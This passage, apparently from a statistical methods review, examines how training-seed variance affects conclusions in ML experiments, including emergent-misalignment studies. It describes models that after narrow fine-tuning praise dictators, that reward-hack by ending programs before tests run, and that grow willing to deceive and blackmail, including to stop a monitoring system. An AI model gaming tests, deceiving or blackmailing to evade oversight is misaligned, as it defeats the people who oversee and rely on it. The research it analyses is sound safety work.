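| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
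| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds gives strong evidence that training from scratch reduces bias on these 60 occupations. To test whether the reduction would hold for other occupations, the bootstrap must resample the occupations as well, and the evidence is then weak.

If the resampled differences are roughly normal, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.027 when resampling only seeds, 0.041 when resampling only occupations and 0.057 when resampling both. Training hundreds more models would leave most of the uncertainty from the occupations, so including more occupations in the test would have helped more than adding training runs.

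### Why 125 models are not 125 observations

Five fine-tuned models from one pre-training run share everything that this run left in the weights. They show how much fine-tuning varies, but together they are still only one draw of the pre-training seed. The Multi-Bootstrap therefore averages over the fine-tuning runs within each pre-training seed and resamples the 25 pre-training seeds. The variance of the overall mean on a fixed test is

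pre-training variance / 25 + fine-tuning variance / 125.

Treating all 125 models as independent would divide both variances by 125.

Ignoring the pre-training seed would roughly halve the standard error calculated for the mean bias score. For each of the 25 original models, Sellam and colleagues froze the model and trained five classifiers on its output. The averages of these groups of five had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 when the scores were grouped at random, regardless of pre-training seed. The two figures would have been about equal if pre-training had made no difference. The standard error of the overall mean is 0.11 / √25 = 0.022, but treating the 125 scores as independent would give about 0.05 / √25 = 0.010.

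A developer who fine-tunes a single base model has no pre-training seeds to resample. The same bootstrap still works with fine-tuning seeds as the columns, because the fine-tuning runs are independent observations of the recipe applied to that base model. The conclusion may not hold for another base model, however many runs support it.

### Too few seeds

The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap requires many seeds as well as many test items. With few seeds, the method understates the seed variance, as the bootstrap did in the worked example.

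*The MultiBERTs* compares models after one million and two million steps of pre-training, using only five seeds. On one task, accuracy rose from 0.837 to 0.844, with a p-value below 0.001. If all five seeds improve, every resample of the seeds averages to a gain, so the p-value can be close to zero. But if longer training made no difference and each seed were equally likely to go up or down, all five would still improve in one experiment out of 32. Five seeds alone therefore cannot support a p-value as low as 0.001 without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

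*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) also reuses the MultiBERTs data, and it tests a very similar bootstrap in simulations. When most of the variance came from the seed, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per arm, and 94 to 95% of the time with five to eight runs.

The result for five runs looks better than the 10% false-alarm rate that Colas and colleagues found, probably because two errors partly cancel. One is that resampling seeds and items independently roughly triple-counts the variation from particular models reacting differently to particular items, which widens the interval. When Knopov and Shvai reduced this variation by making the simulated models react more alike, coverage fell to 89.7% with five runs and 72.5% with two. Resampling only the items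 was much worse. When seed variance was large, the intervals from that method contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help.

### The method in 2026

BERT is out of date, and it fills in missing words instead of writing answers, so the 25 models reveal little about how current chatbots behave. But researchers still resample seeds and test units together, and doing so can change their conclusions. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) studied models trained on long-term records with five seeds and estimated one effect at 0.0037. Averaging the seeds and resampling only the households in the data gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well widened it to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reported no effect.

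*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) uses one shared draw of test items for all seeds and models. As an added safeguard when there are few seeds, it accepts a claim only if a t-based interval with two degrees of freedom agrees with the bootstrap. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the winning method differed between individual seeds in three comparisons, but the average over five seeds gave the same ranking in over 95% of resamples. According to the paper, this shows that the observed average is stable, but does not establish that five seeds are enough.

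Many experiments have several seeds for some training conditions and only one for others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, resamples the test questions and adds a separate term for seed variance. It estimates this term from all conditions with more than one seed and applies it to those with one. This is better than ignoring seed variance, but it assumes that the variance is about the same in every condition.

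### Repeated pre-training after BERT

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the experiment with Pythia, an open family of models that generate text. They trained nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size with the original Pythia models. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but the individual answers were not. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

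Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers with sudden jumps in training error. A team that trained only three of the ten seeds at that size, chosen at random, would have missed both outliers nearly half the time.

Gender-bias scores also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between models, but they do not test that explanation. With BERT, at least some of the variation was real. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on each of two pre-trained models and found average bias scores of 0.368 for one and 0.571 for the other (p = 0.009).

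*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds of each Pythia size. For part of training, the seeds became less alike even though all were improving. Seeds of the larger models later became more similar again, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Seeds differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a score that depends on unusual content may vary more between seeds than average accuracy suggests.

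Some abilities appear under one seed but not another. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the Pythia models a sequence of numbers to repeat. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned the task. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that scores near the size where an ability first appears form separate clusters across seeds, and uses 80 partly reinitialised models per data mixture to look for them. If a fifth of all seeds lack an ability, five random seeds will all have it about a third of the time, and resampling those five cannot reveal the cluster that lacks it.

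## A Greek-language fine-tune in which the seed outweighed every intervention

A few runs can easily miss a rare bad one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) happened to get a bad run among their first three, and it overturned conclusions from weeks of earlier experiments.

The fine-tuning was meant to make language models reason in Greek. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers. The original models wrote their traces in English or a mixture of languages even when the question was in Greek. The fine-tuning used LoRA on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. The seed experiment used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with 36 billion weights, of which about 4 billion are active at a time.

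Fine-tuning didn't improve accuracy. On a 1,000-question Greek test of mathematics, commonsense and logic, the original model scored 77.2% and the best of 15 fine-tuned models scored 76.5%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed the training data and built five more versions of it, without success. They then trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

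*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a competition entry. With the original seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. Across three new seeds, the average error was about 0.040 at every size.

### What the 7.7 points mean

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points, which is how far a score might move with a different set of questions. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across their three runs was 4.4 points, so error bars that cover only the choice of questions leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

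However, the 7.7-point range of the three runs is too small to use as a null threshold. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, two runs of an unchanged recipe will differ by more than 7.7 points about 22% of the time. The 5% threshold for comparing two single runs is 1.96 × √2 × 4.4, or 12.2 points. The five withdrawn conclusions therefore had even less support than a comparison with the 7.7-point range suggests.

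The same noise undermines one of the study's negative findings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored the training traces for signs of real reasoning, such as noticing and correcting a mistake. They then trained one model on the best 15,607 traces and another on 15,607 picked at random. The models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, and they concluded that data selection "does nothing". But with one run of each and a seed standard deviation of 4.4 points, the 95% interval for the benefit of selection runs from about −12 to +13 points. Selection may be useless, but this comparison could not have detected a benefit of several points.

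### Eleven runs or four hundred

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs they would have needed to detect their effects with 90% power. They used the run-count formula from the worked example, with 1.28 in place of 0.84 for the higher power. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, it gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 4.4² / 6.3² = 10.2,

so each arm needs 11 runs. An effect of 3.2 points needs 40. They could not afford either.

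The formula requires the true standard deviation, but 4.4 is an estimate from three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-square distribution. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. The sum is also twice the estimated variance, so the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the estimate. For the Greek models, that is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report.

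The number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it is even more uncertain than the standard deviation itself. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, publishes the interval for several sample sizes. The last column below applies these intervals to the 6.3-point effect, assuming each pilot gave the same estimate of 4.4 points.

| Runs in the pilot | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs needed per arm |
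|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 3 to about 400 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 4 to 85 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 5 to 35 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 7 to 20 |

The upper end of the first row is unrealistic. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used another recipe to train models on several versions of the data, and those models scored between 64.4 and 69.9%, which would be very unlikely if the standard deviation were anywhere near 27.7 points. The interval doesn't reflect those results because it is calculated from only the three scores. A true standard deviation of 8 points is more plausible, but would still require 34 runs per arm.

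*AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) shows how unreliable three runs can be. Islam compared the accuracy of a standard LoRA method for compressed models with that of a faster variant. After three runs of each, the faster method's accuracy had 71 times the variance of the standard method's (p = 0.03), so it looked far less reproducible. The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth run of each, and to 1.2 after six.

Islam also trained the variant three times with the same seed. The standard deviation was 0.24 points, almost the same as the 0.25 points across six different seeds. His software did not force deterministic computation, and the resulting nondeterminism alone seems to have produced all the variation. Sharing a seed between arms can therefore cancel very little of this variation in LoRA training too.

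### Occasional failures

The chi-square interval assumes that scores are normally distributed, and the Greek runs' scores may not be. Two were within 0.2 points of each other and the third was almost 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three fails like this, but one failure in three runs is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for the failure rate goes from 1% to 91%. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only the two similar runs, they might have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

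*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a starker case from fine-tuning the language model Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed completely. When training sometimes fails outright, the failure rate is more useful than a standard deviation, but estimating it takes many runs.

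### The accuracy effect that survived

One comparison in the Greek study had nearly enough runs. Six of the 15 Qwen models were trained only on reasoning traces, and the other nine had a second training phase that added ordinary conversations. The reasoning-only models averaged 73.6% and the two-phase models 66.7%, and a permutation test that treated each model as one observation gave p = 0.0008. The six reasoning-only models included all three seed runs, so the bad run lowered their average.

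These models were left over from earlier experiments, and the two groups had different mixtures of data versions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos swapped labels only between models with the same data version, 16 arrangements remained and the p-value rose to 0.125. The lowest possible value was 0.0625, so this stricter test could not have reached the 5% level. The result is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that the second phase is the reason. With OpenAI's Gpt-OSS model the order was reversed (62.5% against 68.1%), although each recipe was run only once.

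### Seed variance differs between behaviours

The seed had very different effects on other scores from the same three models.

| Score | The three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 | 4.4 |
| Logic score (%) | 56.2, 35.6, 54.0 | 11.3 |
| Missing answer line (%) | 10, 41, 3 | 20.2 |
| Greek share of the trace | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 |
| Length of the trace (words) | 132, 148, 152 | 10.6 |

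All three models reasoned in Greek, and their traces had similar lengths. But the share of responses missing the answer line requested in the prompt ranged from 3% to 41%. The recipe would therefore look very stable or close to useless depending on whether a developer checked only the language of the traces or only the missing answers.

Most of the fall in average accuracy came from logic. The average weights mathematics, commonsense and logic equally, so the 20.6-point difference in logic between the first two runs accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between their averages. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its accuracy on the other two classes stayed the same. The model had switched from answering "true" to "unknown". Kirouane and Petrocheilos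 see this as a change in the model's default answer rather than in its ability to reason. A safety score that averages several kinds of prompt could hide a similar shift in one of them.

The Greek share of the trace is at its maximum and cannot vary upwards, a caveat the paper also gives. The zero in the table may therefore be weak evidence of how stable the behaviour would be at 0.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider trace length better evidence of stability because it has no such ceiling.

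However, the standard deviation of trace length across seeds is about 7% of its mean, slightly more than the 6% for accuracy. Trace length looks stable because this variation is small next to the change from fine-tuning. The original model's median trace was 1,010 words, and fine-tuning changed it by about 80 seed standard deviations, so a single run is enough to see the change. Detecting a ten-word difference between two fine-tuning recipes with 80% power would take about 18 runs per arm.

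In *ufakzeka-1*, Teke (2026) found similar differences in a small Turkish chat model. Three runs on identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 tests of whether the model remembered the user's name after a long story. If the three models were equally good, random variation in the answers would give a standard deviation of about 3 failures, but the observed value was 7.5. The share of evasive answers ranged from 4.2% to 9.1%. But after Teke added missing kinds of examples to the training data, refusals of requests about chemical, biological and incendiary weapons stayed the same across seeds. The released model refused all 64 requests, so this score was also at its ceiling.

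A null threshold for one behaviour therefore can't be used for another. This mattered when Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their released Qwen model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the requested format. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%, but they did not count this as a gain because it was within the 7.7-point range. They did count a fall in missing answer lines from 24.1% to 2.5%, although this score had varied by 38 points between seeds in the earlier training.

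A control run with random rewards provides better evidence than that comparison. It ended with a rate of 22.1%, while three versions of the reward all brought the rate down to between 2.5 and 5.6%. All four runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the seed of the earlier training could not explain the difference. But each version had only one run, so the variance between reinforcement learning seeds is unknown.

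### Fairness in speech recognition

The number of runs needed can differ greatly even between measures of the same general property. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recognition model with six seeds and measured how unequal its error rates were between groups of speakers. They also varied how strongly the model compresses the audio, so that they could compare the effect of a deliberate change with the effect of the seed.

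In nine runs that combined three seeds with three compression levels, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For the same nine models and test recordings, compression explained about 90% of the variation in the gaps between age groups and between men and women, and the seed explained less than 10%.

Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. On recordings similar to the training data, the six seeds' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on Common Voice.

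Ginjala and colleagues propose counting two single runs as different only if they differ by more than 2.77 seed standard deviations (1.96 × √2). They also calculate how many runs would give 80% power to detect a change of 0.5. The "gap" below is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall rate. The "ratio" is the highest group rate divided by the lowest.

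| Metric | Seed standard deviation | Threshold for two single runs | Runs per arm for a change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

A change of 0.5 is nearly five standard deviations for the first metric and less than half of one for the last, which explains most of the difference in the final column. Detecting a change of one standard deviation would take about 16 runs per arm for any of the metrics. Developers should therefore decide, for each metric, the smallest change that matters.

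The thresholds are somewhat too low because they use a multiplier of 2.77, while the t-based multiplier for six runs is 3.64. The run counts are also rough. The estimate of 94 is based on six runs and could be anything from 37 to about 560, and Ginjala and colleagues describe the figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

More test data would not fix the accent metric's variation between seeds. Increasing the accent recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 shrank the uncertainty from the choice of recordings to a ninth, but the seed standard deviation only fell from 1.273 to 1.219. Much of this variation comes from overall accuracy. Runs that make more errors overall also tend to have a higher ratio between the worst and best accent groups (correlation 0.94).

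### Seed variance differs between training regimes

When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 460 to 960 hours and included more varied speech, the number of runs needed for the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. But the seed standard deviation rose by 37% between 100 and 460 hours, so more data does not always make training more repeatable.

The fine-tuning method may also affect how much results vary between seeds. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a study of a small model that writes database queries, reports a standard deviation in accuracy across three seeds of 6.3 points for the smallest LoRA setting and 0.8 points for full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The ratio of the variances is about 69, almost the same as the ratio that disappeared after a fourth run in Islam's experiment. Three larger LoRA settings also had standard deviations of about 4 points,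 which makes the difference more believable, but some LoRA runs on compressed models were as stable as full fine-tuning.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, provide much stronger evidence because they used 15 seeds per method. They trained classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the rates chosen in advance, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.99 points for LoRA and 0.39 for full fine-tuning. Three poor LoRA runs accounted for most of the difference. With LoRA's learning rate cut to a quarter of its original value, its standard deviation fell to 0.65 points and its average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.4%.

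According to the run-count formula, detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would take 63 LoRA runs per arm at the original learning rate and 7 at the lower one. Tuning the recipe before the experiment can therefore save far more computation than it uses. A null threshold from the old learning rate no longer applies after the change.

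## Emergent misalignment: counting runs instead of answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, and the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in some of its answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

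Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. They also warned that the strength of the effect varies between training seeds. Later studies have collected many answers from each model but still used few training runs per condition.

### Twelve models, two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how widely the effect occurs. They trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code, and they report two seeds for all but one of the models. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. A judge model scored the 720 answers from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the average score after secure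 code minus the average score after insecure code, so a positive number means that the model scored as less aligned after insecure code.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Seeds with a significant rise in misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < .001) | +4.42 (p < .001) | both |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < .001) | +1.21 (p < .001) | both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = .051) | +2.06 (p < .001) | one |
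| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = .205) | +2.29 (p = .010) | one |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = .192) | +1.00 (p < .001) | one |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | none |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (p = .274) | +0.28 (p = .265) | none |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent when it is significant on both seeds. Because only the first two models meet this standard, they conclude that emergent misalignment is "far from universal".

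The p-values come from Welch's t-test on the scores of two models' answers. The test therefore treats each answer as one observation and compares two trained models, not the training recipes that produced them.

With only the first seed of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Schreiber and Goldstein would have reported that insecure code probably makes the model slightly worse, and with only the second, that it makes the model significantly better. More answers would not have settled the question. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.18. Ten times as many answers would reduce both to less than 0.06, and if the measured effects stayed the same, each would then be at least six standard errors from zero, in opposite directions.

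### When seeds only seem to disagree

Two seeds do not necessarily differ just because one gives a significant result and the other does not. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The two effects differ by 0.95, and the standard error of that difference is 1.38, so evaluation noise alone can easily explain the gap.

These standard errors are also too large for 720 independent answers per model. Scores between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most 5, so the standard error of the difference between two averages of 720 scores can't exceed 0.26. A standard error of 1.06 is possible only with fewer than 50 scores per model. The paper excluded answers that consisted of code, which may have removed most of this model's answers.

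The same check on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives a gap of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.25. Evaluation noise alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. The table and its appendix give exact p-values on both seeds for seven models, and the Llama model is the only one whose seeds clearly differ. Across seven comparisons, noise alone would produce at least one such gap about 3% of the time. The study is therefore weaker evidence of seed variance than its mixed verdicts suggest.

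The consistency rule produces mixed verdicts even without any seed variance. If insecure code had the same effect in every run and each test had 80% power, only one of the two seeds would give a significant result in 32% of cases. Because the rule is strict, the true number of susceptible models could well be higher than the 2 out of 12 that passed it.

A test that counts each seed's effect as one observation has the opposite problem. With two seeds there is only one degree of freedom, so the t multiplier is 12.7. The p-value is 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.054 for Qwen3-235B, so neither of the two consistent models reaches the 5% level. Qwen3-235B has the lower p-value, despite an effect less than a third as large, because its two seeds happened to give similar results. This is not a reason to doubt the DeepSeek effect, because a fall of three to four points on a ten-point scale is far larger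 than any gap between seeds in the study. But that argument relies on the other models' runs to judge how much DeepSeek-V3.1 varies, because two DeepSeek runs are too few to show it.

Schreiber and Goldstein do use a suitable unit of analysis for one of their claims. They average each model's effect over its seeds and correlate the averages with model size, so each of the 13 models (the 12 open ones and GPT-4o) counts once. The correlation is 0.67 (p = 0.012). Some of these models are closely related, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, so 13 overstates the number of independent data points.

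Their practical advice is to stop training early, because models learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned. Qwen3-235B's last safe step was 24 of 40 with one seed and 12 with the other, so a developer could not reuse one run's stopping point in the next. A checkpoint counted as safe if its p-value was at least 0.05. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the second seed, the final standard error implies that a fall of up to 1.7 points could pass as safe.

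Seed variance matters less when the data have a stronger effect. Training on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models. Other researchers have used controlled amounts of such advice to calibrate their tests.

### The same data with runs as the unit

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) analysed one experiment both by answer and by run. They studied emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect its training reward without doing the task. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning also became more willing to deceive and blackmail.

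A known remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny tested whether training the model before reinforcement learning could have the same effect, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

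They trained four reinforcement learning runs with the documents and five without. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, eight of which come from 101 test scenarios. For the error bars in their main chart, they pooled the scenario scores from all runs in a condition and bootstrapped over them. They note that this treats each evaluation sample as the unit of analysis and can understate the variation between runs. A condition with five runs has about 500 scenario scores but only five observations of the training recipe.

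They therefore repeat the main comparisons in an appendix, using the permutation test described in the worked example. They reduce each run to the average score of its final model, then compare the observed difference between the arms with the differences from all 126 ways of labelling four of the nine runs "with documents". The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so no other labelling gives as large a difference, and the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

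This is also the smallest p-value the design can give. When both arms have the same number of runs, swapping all the labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so at least two labellings always count towards the p-value.

| Runs in the two arms | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
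| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The possible p-values are also widely spaced. Jose and Stastny repeated the test without one of the ten measures, a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to stop the company from adopting a monitoring system. The p-values rose to 0.016 (2/126) against the runs without documents and 0.024 (3/126) against the inoculated runs, because one other labelling in the first comparison and two in the second now gave a difference at least as large as the real one.

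The same p-value of 0.008 could come from a narrow or a huge gap between the groups, so readers also need the individual scores, which Jose and Stastny plot. They also plot bootstrap intervals over runs, but these tend to be too narrow with four or five runs per condition, as the worked example showed.

### What a permutation test over runs leaves out

The permutation test assumes that, without an effect, run scores in both arms would have the same distribution, including the same spread. If a change made scores vary more between runs without shifting the average, the test could give too many false positives, especially when the arm with more variation has fewer runs. The four runs with documents span a wider range than the five without. Unequal spread is still an unlikely explanation for the result because the two groups do not overlap, but it would be a serious concern if the p-value were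 near 0.05.

A second limit is that the four runs with documents seem to have started from one model trained once on the documents, judging by the chart of individual runs, which shows a single starting model. If so, they are four observations of the reinforcement learning but only one of the document training, much as five fine-tuned copies of one BERT model are one observation of its pre-training. The p-value then supports a conclusion about this document-trained model, and repeating the document training with a new seed might lead to more or less misalignment. Jose and Stastny also trained models on other mixtures of documents, but used them to check for misalignment before reinforcement learning.

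Some runs never learned to cheat, and the training curves average these separately, which makes sense for a claim about models that cheat. A developer who wants to know the effect of the whole recipe should include every run in its arm's average, because any increase in how many runs learn to cheat is part of that effect. The documents did make cheating more common, and nearly every run that used them was cheating after 10 to 15 steps.

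With so few runs, the design can detect only large effects. The two ranges suggest a standard deviation between runs of very roughly 0.07. The t-based method from the worked example then gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.14 for four runs against five, which is nearly half the average score of the cheating models without documents. Inoculated models scored much like models that never learned to cheat, but the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between them.

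### Borrowing seed variance

A permutation test over runs is impossible when each condition has only one run. For such conditions, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses the seed variance from conditions with more runs. One of its experiments tests whether a fixed amount of bad training data does more harm when it covers four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sport) than when it covers one. The experiment measures harm by how much training raises the log-probability, in nats, of prewritten misaligned answers to 52 prompts.

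Of the 22 conditions in this experiment that required training, 16 had a single run. The paper tests differences by randomly flipping the signs of the per-prompt results, repeated 10,000 times. The main differences reach p = 0.0001, the smallest value that 10,000 repetitions allow. With so few runs, a permutation test over runs could not produce a p-value nearly this small. The paper's test can because it permutes prompts, so its result applies to new prompts but not to new training runs.

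To cover new runs as well, the paper adds a seed term to its intervals. It describes the method in words, and the usual formulas for it are as follows. If condition j has n_j runs with a variance of s_j² between them,

pooled seed variance s² = Σ (n_j − 1) s_j² / Σ (n_j − 1),

where the sums include only conditions with at least two runs. For the difference between conditions A and B,

variance of the difference = variance from the choice of prompts + s² (1/n_A + 1/n_B).

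In this experiment, variation between training seeds adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. The pooled standard deviation between seeds is 0.21 nats. The mixture of four kinds of bad data had three runs and a matching mixture of harmless data had two, so the seed term in the variance is 0.21² × (1/3 + 1/2), or about 0.04. The difference between the mixtures is 13.0 nats with an interval of 8.5 to 17.5, which corresponds to a total variance of about 5.2. More than 99% of that variance comes from having only 52 prompts, so adding prompts would narrow the interval far more than adding runs.

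Another experiment in the same paper has a much smaller effect, and its analysis does not account for variation between training seeds. It compares one run each of ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning prevented from changing the weights along eight directions linked to misalignment, and fine-tuning with eight random directions blocked. Blocking the linked directions lowered the misalignment measure by 0.54 nats, and blocking the random ones lowered it by 0.15. The p-value for the 0.54-nat drop is 0.033 when calculated over individual test items and 0.052 when calculated over prompts.

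The pooled standard deviation for this measure in the first experiment is 0.18 nats. If it applied here, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.50 nats 5% of the time. The drop of 0.54 nats would be just above this threshold, and the 0.39-nat difference between it and the random control would be below it. The 0.18 figure is only a guess for the second experiment, which trained fewer of the weights, used more prompts and used the same seed for its three runs. It is still a reason to repeat the runs before concluding that these particular directions matter.

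### When conditions do not share a variance

The six repeated conditions give only seven degrees of freedom, so even if all conditions share one seed variance, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.42 nats. Only one of the 13 conditions that trained on a single subject had a second run. For the other 12, the estimate comes mostly from conditions that trained on mixtures of subjects, which may differ from single-subject conditions in how much they vary between seeds.

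Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how pooling can mislead. The two seeds differ by 0.05 points for one Qwen model and by 1.36 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Pooling the 11 pairs gives a standard deviation of 0.53 points, which puts the threshold for the average of two seeds at 0.83. The two consistent models exceed it, and so do Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. But the p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply evaluation noise of about 1 point per seed, before any variation from training. The pooled standard deviation is therefore much too small for that model, because the pool includes models with less noise.

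The error can be large when conditions use different training methods. The safety classifiers in the previous section had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.39 points with full fine-tuning and 1.99 with LoRA. If both methods were equally accurate on average, a researcher who estimated the variance from full fine-tuning and then compared one run of each method would get a false alarm about 59% of the time. Variances also commonly differ when one arm's rate is near zero, because the rate of a model that almost never misbehaves can vary only a little between seeds, while the changed arm's rate may vary much more.

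*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) limits this risk by pooling more narrowly. The study ran ten seeds of its baseline and used four representative conditions to set the intervals for all the others. It allowed the variance to differ with the kind of explanation in the data and how the model used it, but assumed the variance was constant across other factors, such as details of the task. Researchers who can afford only a few extra runs can do something similar by running a second seed for several dissimilar conditions, including at least one with the training change. This adds as many degrees of freedom to the pooled estimate as repeating the baseline the same number of times, and a very large gap between the two seeds in one condition may reveal that the variances are unequal.

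## A drift test calibrated with known doses of harmful data

When Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant effect in a model, training on insecure code might not have changed it, or their test might have been too weak to detect the change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tries to distinguish these cases. He calculates the smallest change his test can detect, then runs the test on models trained with known amounts of harmful data. This single-author preprint is dated October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

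### Doses as positive controls

Kaplan used LoRA to fine-tune two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions from a published dataset. The dataset has two answers to each question, one correct and one subtly harmful. The dose is the percentage of questions that he paired with the harmful answer. He trained Qwen at eleven doses from 0 to 100% and Llama at four. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same at every dose, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

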